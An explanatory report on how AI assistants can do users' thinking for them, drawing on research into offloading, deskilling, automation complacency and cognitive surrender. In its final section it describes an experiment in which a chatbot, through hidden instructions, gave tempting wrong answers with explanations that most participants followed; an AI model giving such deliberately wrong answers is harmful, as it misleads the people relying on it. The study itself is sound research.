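# Detecting When an AI Model Is Doing the User's Thinking Instead of Supporting It

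## What counts as doing the user's thinking?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which use large language models to answer requests in ordinary language, help people with homework, code, letters and decisions. An assistant gives *support* when it offers help, such as a hint or an explanation, that leaves the central reasoning to the user. *Substitution* occurs when it does the reasoning the user would otherwise have done and hands over the result. The difference matters when the user wants to be able to do the task as well as have it finished.

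Take a user who is stuck on this problem:

(7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6

To solve it, the user has to see that the bracket comes first, remember that subtracting fractions requires a common denominator, turn 1/2 into 4/8, subtract to get 3/8, multiply to get 15/48, and reduce that to 5/16. An assistant could reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | What the assistant might write | Mental work left to the user |
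|---|---|---|
| A question back | "What has to happen to 1/2 before you can take it away from 7/8?" | Recalling the rule about denominators, and every calculation |
| A hint | "Do the bracket first: give both fractions the same denominator, then subtract." | Finding the denominator, converting, subtracting, and then the whole multiplication |
| One intermediate result | "The bracket comes to 3/8." | Multiplying by 5/6 and reducing |
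| The full solution | "7/8 − 4/8 = 3/8, and 3/8 × 5/6 = 15/48 = 5/16." | Reading it, and checking it if the user cares to |

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) classifies help by the numbers it gives the user, for an experiment in which adults practised fractions with an AI tutor. Naming a procedure is guided help, giving the number it yields for the fractions in the problem is an intermediate result, and giving the value of the whole expression is a complete answer. Under this rule, a user who shows some working and asks whether it is right has asked only for guided help, but a user who shows no working and asks "is it 5/16?" has asked for the complete answer, since a yes would finish the problem.

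The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require judging how much work remains, but it doesn't account for which steps the user needs to practise. If a user can multiply fractions but has never understood common denominators, the reply "3/8" removes the only step worth practising. For a user who understands common denominators but struggles to multiply fractions, the same reply removes a routine step and leaves the hard one.

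A reply that gives less away does not always make the user think more. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026), a paper on an AI tutor that adjusts its help to what the learner does, distinguishes the load a system carries from the demand it places on the learner. A flat refusal carries no load and makes no useful demand. A full solution followed by a request to solve a similar problem carries all the load for the first problem, then demands a good deal of the learner. Replying with a question works only if the user answers it, and the paper points out that an AI tutor cannot assume the learner will. Maier and colleagues instructed their tutor never to reply with a question alone.

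### Offloading and asking for help

*Cognitive offloading* means using an external aid to reduce the mental work that a task demands. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, also include bodily movement, so tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture counts, as does setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Such offloading is common and mostly harmless. Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, which describes a self-check for people's AI habits, grants that people have long delegated thinking to notes, calculators and maps, usually with good results. Alam is concerned with the narrower case in which AI takes over effort that a person may want to keep. Maier and colleagues call the plainest version *answer offloading*, which means asking the assistant for the complete answer to a problem one is meant to work out.

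Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* that a calculator takes over a narrow, well-defined job while the person still handles the structure of the problem, whereas a language model can take over the structure as well. They use Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with minimal scrutiny.

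The contrast with the calculator is a good one, but it depends on the user. Subtracting fractions is a narrow task for an engineer, but a ten-year-old is supposed to be learning how to do it, so a calculator that did it would be doing the child's thinking. Surrender is also narrower than substitution, because a user who reads the full solution with suspicion and confirms every line has not surrendered, but still hasn't worked it out.

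The fraction problem leaves out the work of deciding what to ask, because somebody else has already posed the question. *Doom Researching* (2026), a conceptual paper on repetitive information-seeking with AI, sets out a taxonomy that includes this work. A researcher may use AI to convert a unit, which leaves the judgment with the researcher. The researcher may have it summarise a body of literature instead of reading and synthesising it, which replaces a distinct piece of mental work. Or the researcher may use it to determine which questions matter and what to conclude. Counting steps would miss how much that last use hands over, since a student can write every sentence of an essay unaided after the assistant has chosen the thesis.

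These terms describe what the user hands over. Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, distinguished two kinds of help-seeking by why people ask. She drew the distinction in 1981 and restated it in a review, *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (1985). In *executive* help-seeking, people want someone else to solve the problem, so ready-made solutions suit them. In *instrumental* help-seeking, people want to learn how to solve it, so hints and explanations suit them, and they ask for only as much help as they need to carry on alone.

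Nelson-Le Gall was arguing against an older view that asking for help was itself a sign of dependence or immaturity. She observed that children who press on alone without success may be avoiding a judgment of failure rather than learning anything. She also wrote that some problems undoubtedly call for executive help, and that the harm comes from continuing to rely on others for more than one needs.

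Her distinction concerns purpose, and the wording of a request is only evidence of that purpose. A user may ask for the full solution to study the method and then try the next problem alone. Another may keep asking for hints until there is nothing left to do. To catch the second pattern, Maier and colleagues had their system flag any run of small requests that added up to the whole solution.

### Why finishing the problem is a poor sign of learning

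Both of those users may end up with 5/16 in the answer box, but whether they could do it again is a separate matter. Psychologists distinguish between *performance* and *learning*. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge observable during practice or just after it. They define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports retention over time and transfer, the use of a skill in situations other than the one where the person practised it. An observer can see performance with an assistant directly but has to infer learning, usually from *unaided performance*, which is how well the person does the task without the assistant.

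Performance during practice and lasting learning can move in opposite directions, as experiments showed long before AI assistants existed. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes a classic experiment by John Shea and Robyn Morgan, in which people learned three patterns of hand movement for knocking down small barriers. Some practised one pattern at a time, while others practised all three in random order. The first group improved faster, and their method would have looked better if the study had ended there. But when they were tested in random order ten days later, they seemed to have learned almost nothing, while the other group did well. In a similar experiment in mathematics, students learned formulas for the volumes of solids. A week later, those who had practised a mix of problem types solved 63 percent of new problems, compared with 20 percent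 for those who had practised one type at a time.

Bjork and Bjork explain the pattern by distinguishing *retrieval strength* from *storage strength*. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and in their theory it alone determines current performance. Storage strength is how firmly a memory is connected to everything else the person knows; it slows forgetting and speeds relearning. Storage strength grows most when retrieval takes some work, and further practice adds little or nothing when a skill is already as accessible as it can be. On this account, a user with a solution on the screen is poorly placed to learn, because the method is visible and they don't need to retrieve anything.

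*Desirable difficulties* are obstacles that slow practice but improve learning, such as spacing out study sessions and self-testing. The one most relevant to AI help is generation, which means producing an answer or a procedure instead of being shown it. Bjork and Bjork say that learners who are shown something they could have generated rob themselves of "a powerful learning opportunity".

The words "could have generated" matter because a difficulty becomes undesirable when the learner lacks the prior knowledge or cues to succeed (Bjork, 2016, *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*). A user who has never seen common denominators will learn little from a question about them but may learn a lot from reading a solution. So the four replies can't be ranked from best to worst for every user.

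However, Bjork and Bjork also report that trying to answer can make later study more effective even when the learner is bound to get the answer wrong. A user who has spent two minutes getting nowhere may therefore learn more from the same full solution than one who asked for it straight away.

Users are poor at noticing any of this. *Metacognition* is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking, and people tend to mistake ease for learning when they monitor it. People who had practised keystroke patterns one at a time were markedly overconfident when they predicted their next-day scores, while people who had mixed the patterns predicted theirs quite closely. Rereading a chapter creates a familiarity that feels like understanding. A user who has just followed a clear solution to the fraction problem may sincerely say that it makes sense now. This is why an assistant might give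 *metacognitive feedback*, a message that shows users how they have used the assistant and what this meant for their practice.

### Three failures

Complaints that people "rely too much on AI" run together three different things that can go wrong.

The user may accept a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant subtracts the tops and the bottoms separately, gets 6/6 for the bracket, and reports 5/6 as the final result. The user could easily spot the error, because taking something away from 7/8 cannot leave 1. *Reliance* is how far a person depends on a system's output, and *overreliance* is depending on it more than serves the person's goal. Much of the research on reliance concerns advice that may be wrong. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of an automated system that is usually right, as when the user never looks at the bracket. *Automation bias* is following an automated suggestion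 even when other evidence contradicts it, as when the user notices that the bracket cannot equal 1 but enters 5/6 anyway.

The user may also fail to learn from a correct answer. For example, the assistant says the answer to a problem is 5/16, the user enters it, and a week later the user can't start a similar problem.

Or the user may lose a skill they already had, which is called *deskilling*. For example, someone who did such problems fluently a few years ago, but has since handed every one to an AI model, may find that they have forgotten the method.

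Medical writers, who worry about both trainees and experienced doctors, make much the same distinction. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates deskilling from "never-skilling", the failure to develop a skill because AI did the work that would have built it. It also describes "mis-skilling", in which a person learns an AI system's errors and mistakes them for competence. Accepting a wrong answer can lead to mis-skilling. The user above, for example, might come away believing that you subtract fractions top from top and bottom from bottom. The paper also notes that expertise is uneven. A doctor with decades of practice may have only a weak grasp of one rare presentation, and so could lose an old skill in one part of the job while failing to form a new one in another.

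The vocabulary is not settled. Maier and colleagues use "deskilling" both for help that erodes an existing skill and for help that undermines the development of a new one. The two are worth distinguishing because they require different evidence. Showing that someone has lost a skill requires knowing how well they did before. If the claim is that they never acquired it, the comparison is with what they would have learned by practicing without the help.

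Correct help can cause both, so a model that never made a mistake would eliminate wrong answers but would not by itself prevent the other two failures. It might well make them more common, since users have less reason to work through an answer that is always right. Later sections examine the evidence on whether AI help has these effects and how large they are.

The remedies can also conflict. Users need to see the working step by step to catch errors, but showing it to users who were supposed to produce it themselves does that work for them.

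### What a detector would have to establish

To judge from inside the conversation whether it is doing the user's thinking, an assistant would have to know what the user would have done without it. The definition of substitution already contains this condition, which is harder to meet than it looks. A user who asked for the full solution might have reached it alone in five minutes, in which case the user lost some practice. The same user might have given up, in which case the reply replaced little or no reasoning. Or the user might have typed the problem into a calculator, in which case the reply only replaced another aid. Nelson-Le Gall similarly argued that a child's request for help should be judged differently depending on whether the child could easily have managed alone.

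Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task both with and without help, so any answer has to be an estimate. The *offloading score*, which Alam describes as most closely related to PAUSE, reconstructs the workflow a person would have followed without the tool and estimates what share of that workflow the tool spared them.

The assistant would also have to know whether doing the work mattered to the user. A pupil with an exam on Friday and a carpenter cutting a shelf could send an identical message asking for help with a fraction problem that both could solve given time. If the assistant solves it, the pupil loses some practice, while the carpenter saves a few minutes and may not want to get better at fractions. The standard is the user's own goal, which the message may not mention.

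## What happens when people hand memory and navigation to a tool?

Psychologists studied reminders, search engines and satellite navigation well before chatbots arrived. Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* divides this research into two questions: what makes people offload, and how offloading affects their thinking afterwards. The tools in these studies mostly store or find things and do little reasoning. But memory is easier to score than reasoning, so experimenters can work out how much help would have been best for a person and compare it with how much the person took.

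### Why people reach for a reminder

Risko and Gilbert explain offloading through metacognition. People offload partly based on how well they expect to do without the tool, and that expectation can be wrong.

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments that test this with a simple computer task. People drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for a few special circles that must go to a different side. They can either keep these exceptions in mind or drag each special circle next to its destination at the start, so that its position reminds them later, like a parcel left by the front door.

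In one version of the task, people earn ten points for each special circle if they rely on memory, and a smaller number, which varies from trial to trial, if they use reminders. On some trials the experimenters choose the method, so they can measure how accurate people are with each.

Suppose someone remembers 55 percent of the special circles unaided and all of them with reminders. Memory then earns 5.5 points per circle on average, so this person should turn reminders down at 5 points and accept them at 6. The break-even value is

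10 × (accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders)

If the reminders worked only 95 percent of the time, the break-even value would rise to about 5.8 points. Someone who accepts perfect reminders at 4 points per circle earns 40 points over ten circles, but would have earned 55 on average from memory. Because the calculation uses each person's own accuracy, the same rate of reminder use can be too high for one person and too low for another.

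In experiments where people earn points for remembering, they consistently choose reminders more often than would maximize their score. One reason is that they underrate their memory. In one experiment, people's confidence predicted how many reminders they set, even though it was unrelated to how well they remembered. In another, the experimenters described the same level of performance to some people as excellent and to others as leaving room for improvement. The praised group became more confident and used fewer reminders, although their memory was no better.

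Low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because people still used too many reminders after experimenters had made them overconfident. People also seem to use reminders to avoid effort. Paying them for their points reduced the bias, though it didn't eliminate it. If they were only misjudging their memory, payment should make no difference, since they would already be choosing what they believed to be best. Habit matters too. People who had to use reminders in the first half of an experiment tended to keep using them when they were free to stop. Similarly, Storm, Stone and Benjamin (2017) found that people who had used the internet to answer some questions were more likely to use it for later ones, even fairly easy ones.

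Attempts to reduce people's overuse of reminders by making their confidence more accurate have had mixed results. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, improved the accuracy of people's confidence, but people overused reminders as much as before. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had more success with a practice session of only five trials.

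### What people remember of the things they offload

*Google Effects on Memory* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) is the best-known study of what happens when people hand memory to a tool. It contains four experiments, which critics often treat as one.

In the first experiment, 46 undergraduates answered easy or hard trivia questions and then pressed a key to identify the colour of words on a screen. A slow response suggests that the person was already thinking about the word's meaning, which interfered with identifying its colour. The students were slower with computer words such as "Google", especially after hard questions, and the researchers concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

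This experiment failed to replicate. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, reports that Camerer and colleagues repeated it with 234 people, in a project published in 2018, and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times and used computer terms from 2006. They had also given people one six-digit number to remember through a whole block of words, whereas the original study gave a new number before every word. Hesselmann changed the design to meet these objections, tested 117 people and analyzed the data from 89 of them. After hard questions, they responded to computer words and ordinary words at almost the same speed. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

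This failure doesn't affect the other three experiments, which bear on offloading. In those, people read trivia statements and typed them into a computer. They remembered fewer statements when they believed the computer had saved them than when they believed it had erased them, and explicitly telling them to remember made no significant difference. They were better at remembering which folder held a statement than at remembering the statement itself. Schooler and Storm later reproduced the memory loss, but only among people who had already seen that the saved information would be available when they wanted it.

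*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) measured both the gain and the loss from offloading in the same people. In three experiments with 172 students each, students copied an arrangement of pictures on a tablet. They could not see the original and their copy at the same time, so they had to either memorize several pictures at a time or keep going back to look.

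In the first, half the students had to wait two seconds whenever they opened the model. The students who didn't have to wait looked more often, 3.6 times per arrangement against 2.3. They also finished sooner, in 49 seconds against 55, even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time. But on a surprise test later, they put only 5.9 of the 12 pictures back in the right place, against 7.1 for those who had to wait.

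In the second experiment, half the students were warned that a memory test was coming. These students looked at the model less and remembered more. Among students with no delay, the warning raised the score from 4.2 to 5.2 out of eight pictures.

In the third experiment, some students had to copy one picture at a time, which forced them to offload as much as possible:

| Group | Pictures placed correctly, out of 12 | Seconds per arrangement |
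|---|---|---|
| Free choice, no warning | 4.7 | 43 |
| Free choice, warned of the test | 5.2 | 45 |
| Forced to offload, no warning | 1.8 | 35 |
| Forced to offload, warned of the test | 4.2 | 45 |

Heavy offloading greatly lowered the test scores of students who didn't expect a test, but those who did expect one made up most of the loss. The students who expected a test also took ten seconds longer over each arrangement, apparently because they used the time offloading would have saved to memorise the pictures. The warning did not make students with a free choice look less often this time, so the second experiment's result on that point is uncertain.

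Across all three experiments, students who chose to look more often also remembered less. Offloading may not explain all of this, because *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* reports that people with a smaller short-term memory capacity look more often at the model they are copying in the same task. The forced condition is better evidence of offloading's effect, because the researchers decided how much each student offloaded.

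All of these tests cover the particular things that people offloaded, and forgetting a picture one has copied isn't the same as having a worse memory. Gilbert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had used reminders did no worse afterwards without them, at least in the short term. They think fears of long-term decline are overstated because the evidence for them is short-term, and they point out that refusing help has drawbacks too. In one of their studies, people forgot about 45 percent of what they intended to do without reminders and about 5 percent with them.

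### Does the freed capacity go to something else?

Offloading might also help people learn other things. Storm and Stone (2015) found in *Saving-Enhanced Memory* that saving one file improved memory for the next. Their manuscript *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning* describes the design. Twenty students studied a list of ten nouns for 20 seconds, saved the file or closed it without saving, and then studied a second list. When they had saved the first list, they could look at it again before being tested on it. They recalled 43 percent of the second list after saving the first, and 33 percent after not saving it.

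A likely explanation comes from older experiments on deliberate forgetting, in which people who are told they can forget one list learn the next one better. The first list stops competing for attention or getting mixed up with the second. This fits Storm and Stone's finding that the benefit disappeared when saving was unreliable or when the first file was too small to interfere with the second. According to Scientific American, that small file held only two words.

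Capturing something on a device doesn't automatically bring the benefit. Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026), in *Digital amnesia*, ran seven experiments with 892 students who looked at artworks and took screenshots of some. Taking a screenshot of an artwork made students remember it less well, and brought no consistent benefit. They were no better at arithmetic afterwards or at recognising pictures they saw next. They recalled a second set of artworks modestly better, but only under very specific conditions and with lenient scoring.

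Storm and Stone's students knew they had a second list to learn, whereas in most of the screenshot experiments nobody told the students to memorise anything. Perhaps freeing mental capacity helps only people who have something else to use it for, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Navigation

Navigation is a skill, so relying on GPS raises the question of deskilling more directly than saving a list does. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, then had the drivers find objects in two virtual mazes without aid.

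One maze had twelve paths, which the drivers first saw in pairs. They learned which path in each pair led to an object, and then the researchers paired the paths differently to test whether the drivers had built a mental map or learned a series of turns. A driver who knew where the path lay among the landmarks would still find the object, but one who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would go wrong.

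Drivers with more GPS hours relied less on a mental map, but the relationship was weak. GPS hours had a correlation of −0.22 with scores on the first trial after the change of pairs, so they accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in those scores. Five of the eleven navigation measures correlated significantly with lifetime GPS use, and all five correlations were about that size.

Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers in an unplanned follow-up. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on the second trial after the change of pairs, with a correlation of −0.68. With so few people, the plausible range for that correlation was wide, from −0.91 to −0.10, and on the first trial of the same test the correlation was 0.05. Map drawing also declined more among the heavier users. These results are suggestive, but they should be tested in a few hundred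 drivers.

It is also possible that poor navigators use GPS more because they need it. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because drivers with more GPS hours did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. But those self-ratings were a poor guide to ability in this study. They were not significantly related to any score in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse once the pairs changed. A driver could navigate badly, use GPS for that reason, and still report a good sense of direction.

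Topete, He and colleagues (2024) surveyed 249 people for *How is GPS used?* and found that those who felt more dependent on GPS reported a worse sense of direction. Sixty-one of the participants also learned the layout of a virtual campus, and those who felt more dependent tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.34. Use of turn-by-turn directions was more weakly related to performance, and that relation wasn't statistically significant. Topete and colleagues note that people may lose the skill by not exercising it, or may use GPS because they lack confidence, and that each could reinforce the other.

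There is firmer evidence that people who follow GPS along a route learn less about it than people who use a map or no aid, because experiments have compared them directly. This is the same kind of loss as in the copying task.

### Taking the internet's knowledge for one's own

Across nine experiments, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found in *Searching for Explanations* that people who had looked up explanations online rated their own knowledge higher than people who had not. They did so even for topics unrelated to their searches.

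Fisher's participants overestimated what they knew, while people in the reminder experiments underrated themselves, but the two groups were judging different things. People in the reminder experiments predicted their score on a task they had just practised. Fisher's participants judged how well they could explain things that nobody had yet asked them to explain. A person could easily make both mistakes, reaching for help too soon and then overestimating what they know.

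### What carries over to a system that can reason

People offload memory tasks because they avoid effort, doubt themselves and repeat what they did last time. These reasons have little to do with memory itself, so they probably apply to chatbots too. People may offload even more to a chatbot, because it can do harder work in response to a typed sentence. If a two-second wait can change how much students keep in their heads, small differences in how easily people can get a full solution from an assistant could matter too.

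When a tool does people's thinking, they probably also fail to retain whatever they don't process themselves. A student who copies out a worked solution is much like one who copies pictures one at a time. Knowing that an exam is coming may help, provided the student spends the saved time on learning the method.

The calculation of optimal offloading carries over less well, because it counts only the points earned on the task itself. That is reasonable for coloured circles, since nobody needs to get better at remembering them. But a pupil practising fractions also learns from the attempt. If each unaided attempt in the earlier example added two points' worth of later ability, the break-even value for a perfect reminder would rise from 5.5 to 7.5 points. For the carpenter with the shelf, the added value might be zero.

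The calculation also assumes that the tool's accuracy is known. A reminder normally gives back what the user put into it. But when Risko and colleagues secretly added items to people's stored information in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, people rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the added items as genuine. A chatbot's answer is new to the user, so there is no original to compare it with. The user can still check the reasoning, but that takes some of the effort they were hoping to avoid.

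Of these tools, turn-by-turn navigation is the most like an assistant that reasons, because it chooses the route and leaves the driver to follow it. The evidence on its lasting effects is also the most limited, with only thirteen drivers retested after three years.

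## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

A user who checks a chatbot's answers will usually find nothing wrong. After enough correct answers, checking starts to look like wasted effort, so the user checks less and eventually misses a wrong answer. Psychologists studied automation complacency and automation bias in cockpits and control rooms for decades before chatbots existed.

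A complacent pilot may miss a fault because the automatic warning system failed to report it. Automation bias can also lead a pilot to do something wrong because the system recommended it. In one experiment, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine. Every pilot shut it down, but in interviews they said they would only have reduced its power. People's own accounts are therefore weak evidence of how carefully they check.

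### What a check is worth

Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer once in a hundred times. A check takes the user two minutes and catches nine errors in ten, and an error that gets through costs the user an hour. On average, a check then saves

0.01 × 0.9 × 60 minutes = 0.54 minutes

Checking takes two minutes and saves about half a minute on average. It would save time overall only if the assistant were wrong more than 3.7 percent of the time. So a user who stops checking isn't necessarily lazy or gullible.

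Skipping a check doesn't become a mistake when the user does it often. Over a thousand answers, skipping every check saves 2,000 minutes and lets through nine errors that the user would have caught, which take up 540 minutes. Reduced checking is harmful overall only if the user's calculation leaves something out.

People who skip checks may not count the time that errors take from others. If each error takes the user one hour and colleagues or customers another nine, the nine errors take 5,400 minutes in total. Skipping each check was sensible for the person who did it, but together the skipped checks did more harm than good.

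It may also leave out how skipping checks affects the user's ability to check. Suppose that after a year of skipping them, the user would catch only three errors in ten, and a wrong answer to their next question would waste ten hours. A two-minute check would save 5.4 minutes on average for someone who still checks regularly, but only 1.8 minutes for this user. That is less time than the check takes, so checking is no longer worthwhile even when the answer matters. The user also can't tell if the assistant's error rate has gone up.

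### Where attention goes

People sometimes stop checking without deciding to. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who monitored an automated system while doing other tasks by hand. Participants missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They could evidently spot the failures, but the other tasks took their attention.

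An assistant faces a similar problem because it can't see what else the user is doing. A user may check an answer well when doing nothing else but not while also answering email, and may type the same reply either way.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice can't overcome it. Automation bias also affects both groups, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals.

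Experts may still do better than novices. In a 1998 experiment, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than nonpilots, though both groups became complacent. In 2005, researchers gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that identified potential conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed, far fewer controllers detected the conflict than when they worked without it.

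Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Their conclusion may be too strong, since some training has reduced particular kinds of error, but it is a reason to doubt that a permanent notice saying "AI can make mistakes" does much to prevent it.

### The operator who has stopped practising

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation can undermine the people who are supposed to step in when it fails. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over if something went wrong.

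Taking over from a machine requires skill at the controls and enough knowledge of the process to diagnose the fault. Both fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching the machine may now be inexperienced. Yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel.

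Watching the system is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Presumably, making users tick a box to confirm that they have reviewed an AI's answer doesn't guarantee it either. Bainbridge didn't think designers should make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since operators would then stop trusting it.

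Better attention also wouldn't help operators know which of a computer's decisions to reject if the plant uses the computer because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge called checking such a computer "an impossible task".

Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Researchers have since raised similar worries about doctors who use AI in endoscopy. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

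### Which skills airline pilots kept

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, but they may not fade equally. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots' skill at the controls was mostly intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew the arrival that way, they went off course on only one of 48 assignments. They had more trouble holding their speed in the busiest phase of the flight, when they flew by hand with the flight director on.

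The researchers then took away the navigation computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. They also had to follow a published procedure for breaking off the landing.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 |
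| Identifying the point at which to break off the landing | 7 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Flying the published heading after breaking off | 6 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. Only one pilot completed the flight without an error of this kind.

The pilots also had trouble diagnosing faults. The researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made the pilot's altimeter lag. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 visibly compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, which were working. All five of the remaining pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall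 warning.

As the pilots flew, an experimenter asked them roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20 percent of the time with the navigation computer and 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their mental skills unless they actively follow what the automation is doing.

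That is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and a pilot who daydreams in a simulator may navigate badly that day without having lost any skill. The researchers also had no earlier scores to compare with. The difference between manual and mental skills is better supported, because a 1971 study found much the same difference in pilots who had not flown for four months.

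If AI users follow the same pattern, a detector that looked for routine work would miss the problem. A programmer might still fix syntax errors quickly while losing the ability to plan a program or work out why it fails. The detector should look at whether the user decides what to do next, keeps track of what remains, and compares surprising results with another source. A comment such as "that looks odd" wouldn't be enough, since every pilot noticed the faulty altimeter but five didn't check it.

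### Recruiters with good and bad advice

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* asks whether a more accurate AI could lead to worse decisions. It begins with a model much like the calculation above, in which a recruiter can follow an AI's recommendation about a candidate or make the effort to examine the application. The model assumes that this effort always leads to the right decision. Examining the application is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI is wrong, multiplied by the value of a right decision, outweighs the effort.

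Suppose that cost is 20 percent. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, there is a 25 percent chance of error, so the recruiter makes the effort and gets every decision right. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, the chance of error is only 15 percent, so the recruiter follows it and gets 85 percent right. The better AI has led to worse decisions. (In the full model, the AI is more certain about some candidates than others, but the reasoning is the same.)

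Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications each. They judged only the candidates' mathematical ability and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it before the main task.

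Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI, and followed its advice more often. They also did slightly worse, but that difference was statistically significant only on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not when Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interprets the results differently. By his reading of the paper's figures, recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. Recruiters with the better AI may have been less attentive, but they would have been right about 85 percent of the time if they had followed every recommendation. To end up at 74 percent, they must have overruled at least one correct recommendation in eight.

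These figures also undermine the model's assumption that effort leads to the right decision, since recruiters working alone got more than a quarter of their decisions wrong. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification, but the paradox depends on human effort adding something the AI lacks.

Collins also points out that the recruiters' instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", which may have affected how recruiters behaved. He seems right to doubt that the difference in accuracy would replicate, and to be more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

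Recruiters with a lot of experience did better than the others with the 75 percent accurate AI, but worse with the 85 percent accurate AI or the perfect one. They were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, which helps only when the AI is wrong often enough.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people using a chatbot to answer reasoning questions in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The questions were puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

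In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while another 238 could ask ChatGPT for help. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People asked it about slightly more than half the puzzles. They followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

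People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. Both chatbot figures include puzzles people didn't ask it about.

People followed about 80 percent of the wrong answers they received, but this figure overstates the harm because many would have given the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all puzzles. If it did so only on puzzles where people asked for advice, the drop on those puzzles was about 27 points, meaning that about 27 of every hundred wrong answers led to a mistake the person would otherwise have avoided.

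Following a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone stopped thinking. They might have worked on the puzzle, reached the tempting answer themselves, and then seen the chatbot confirm it. Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, but in this experiment they measured people's answers, not how much people scrutinised the AI's answers.

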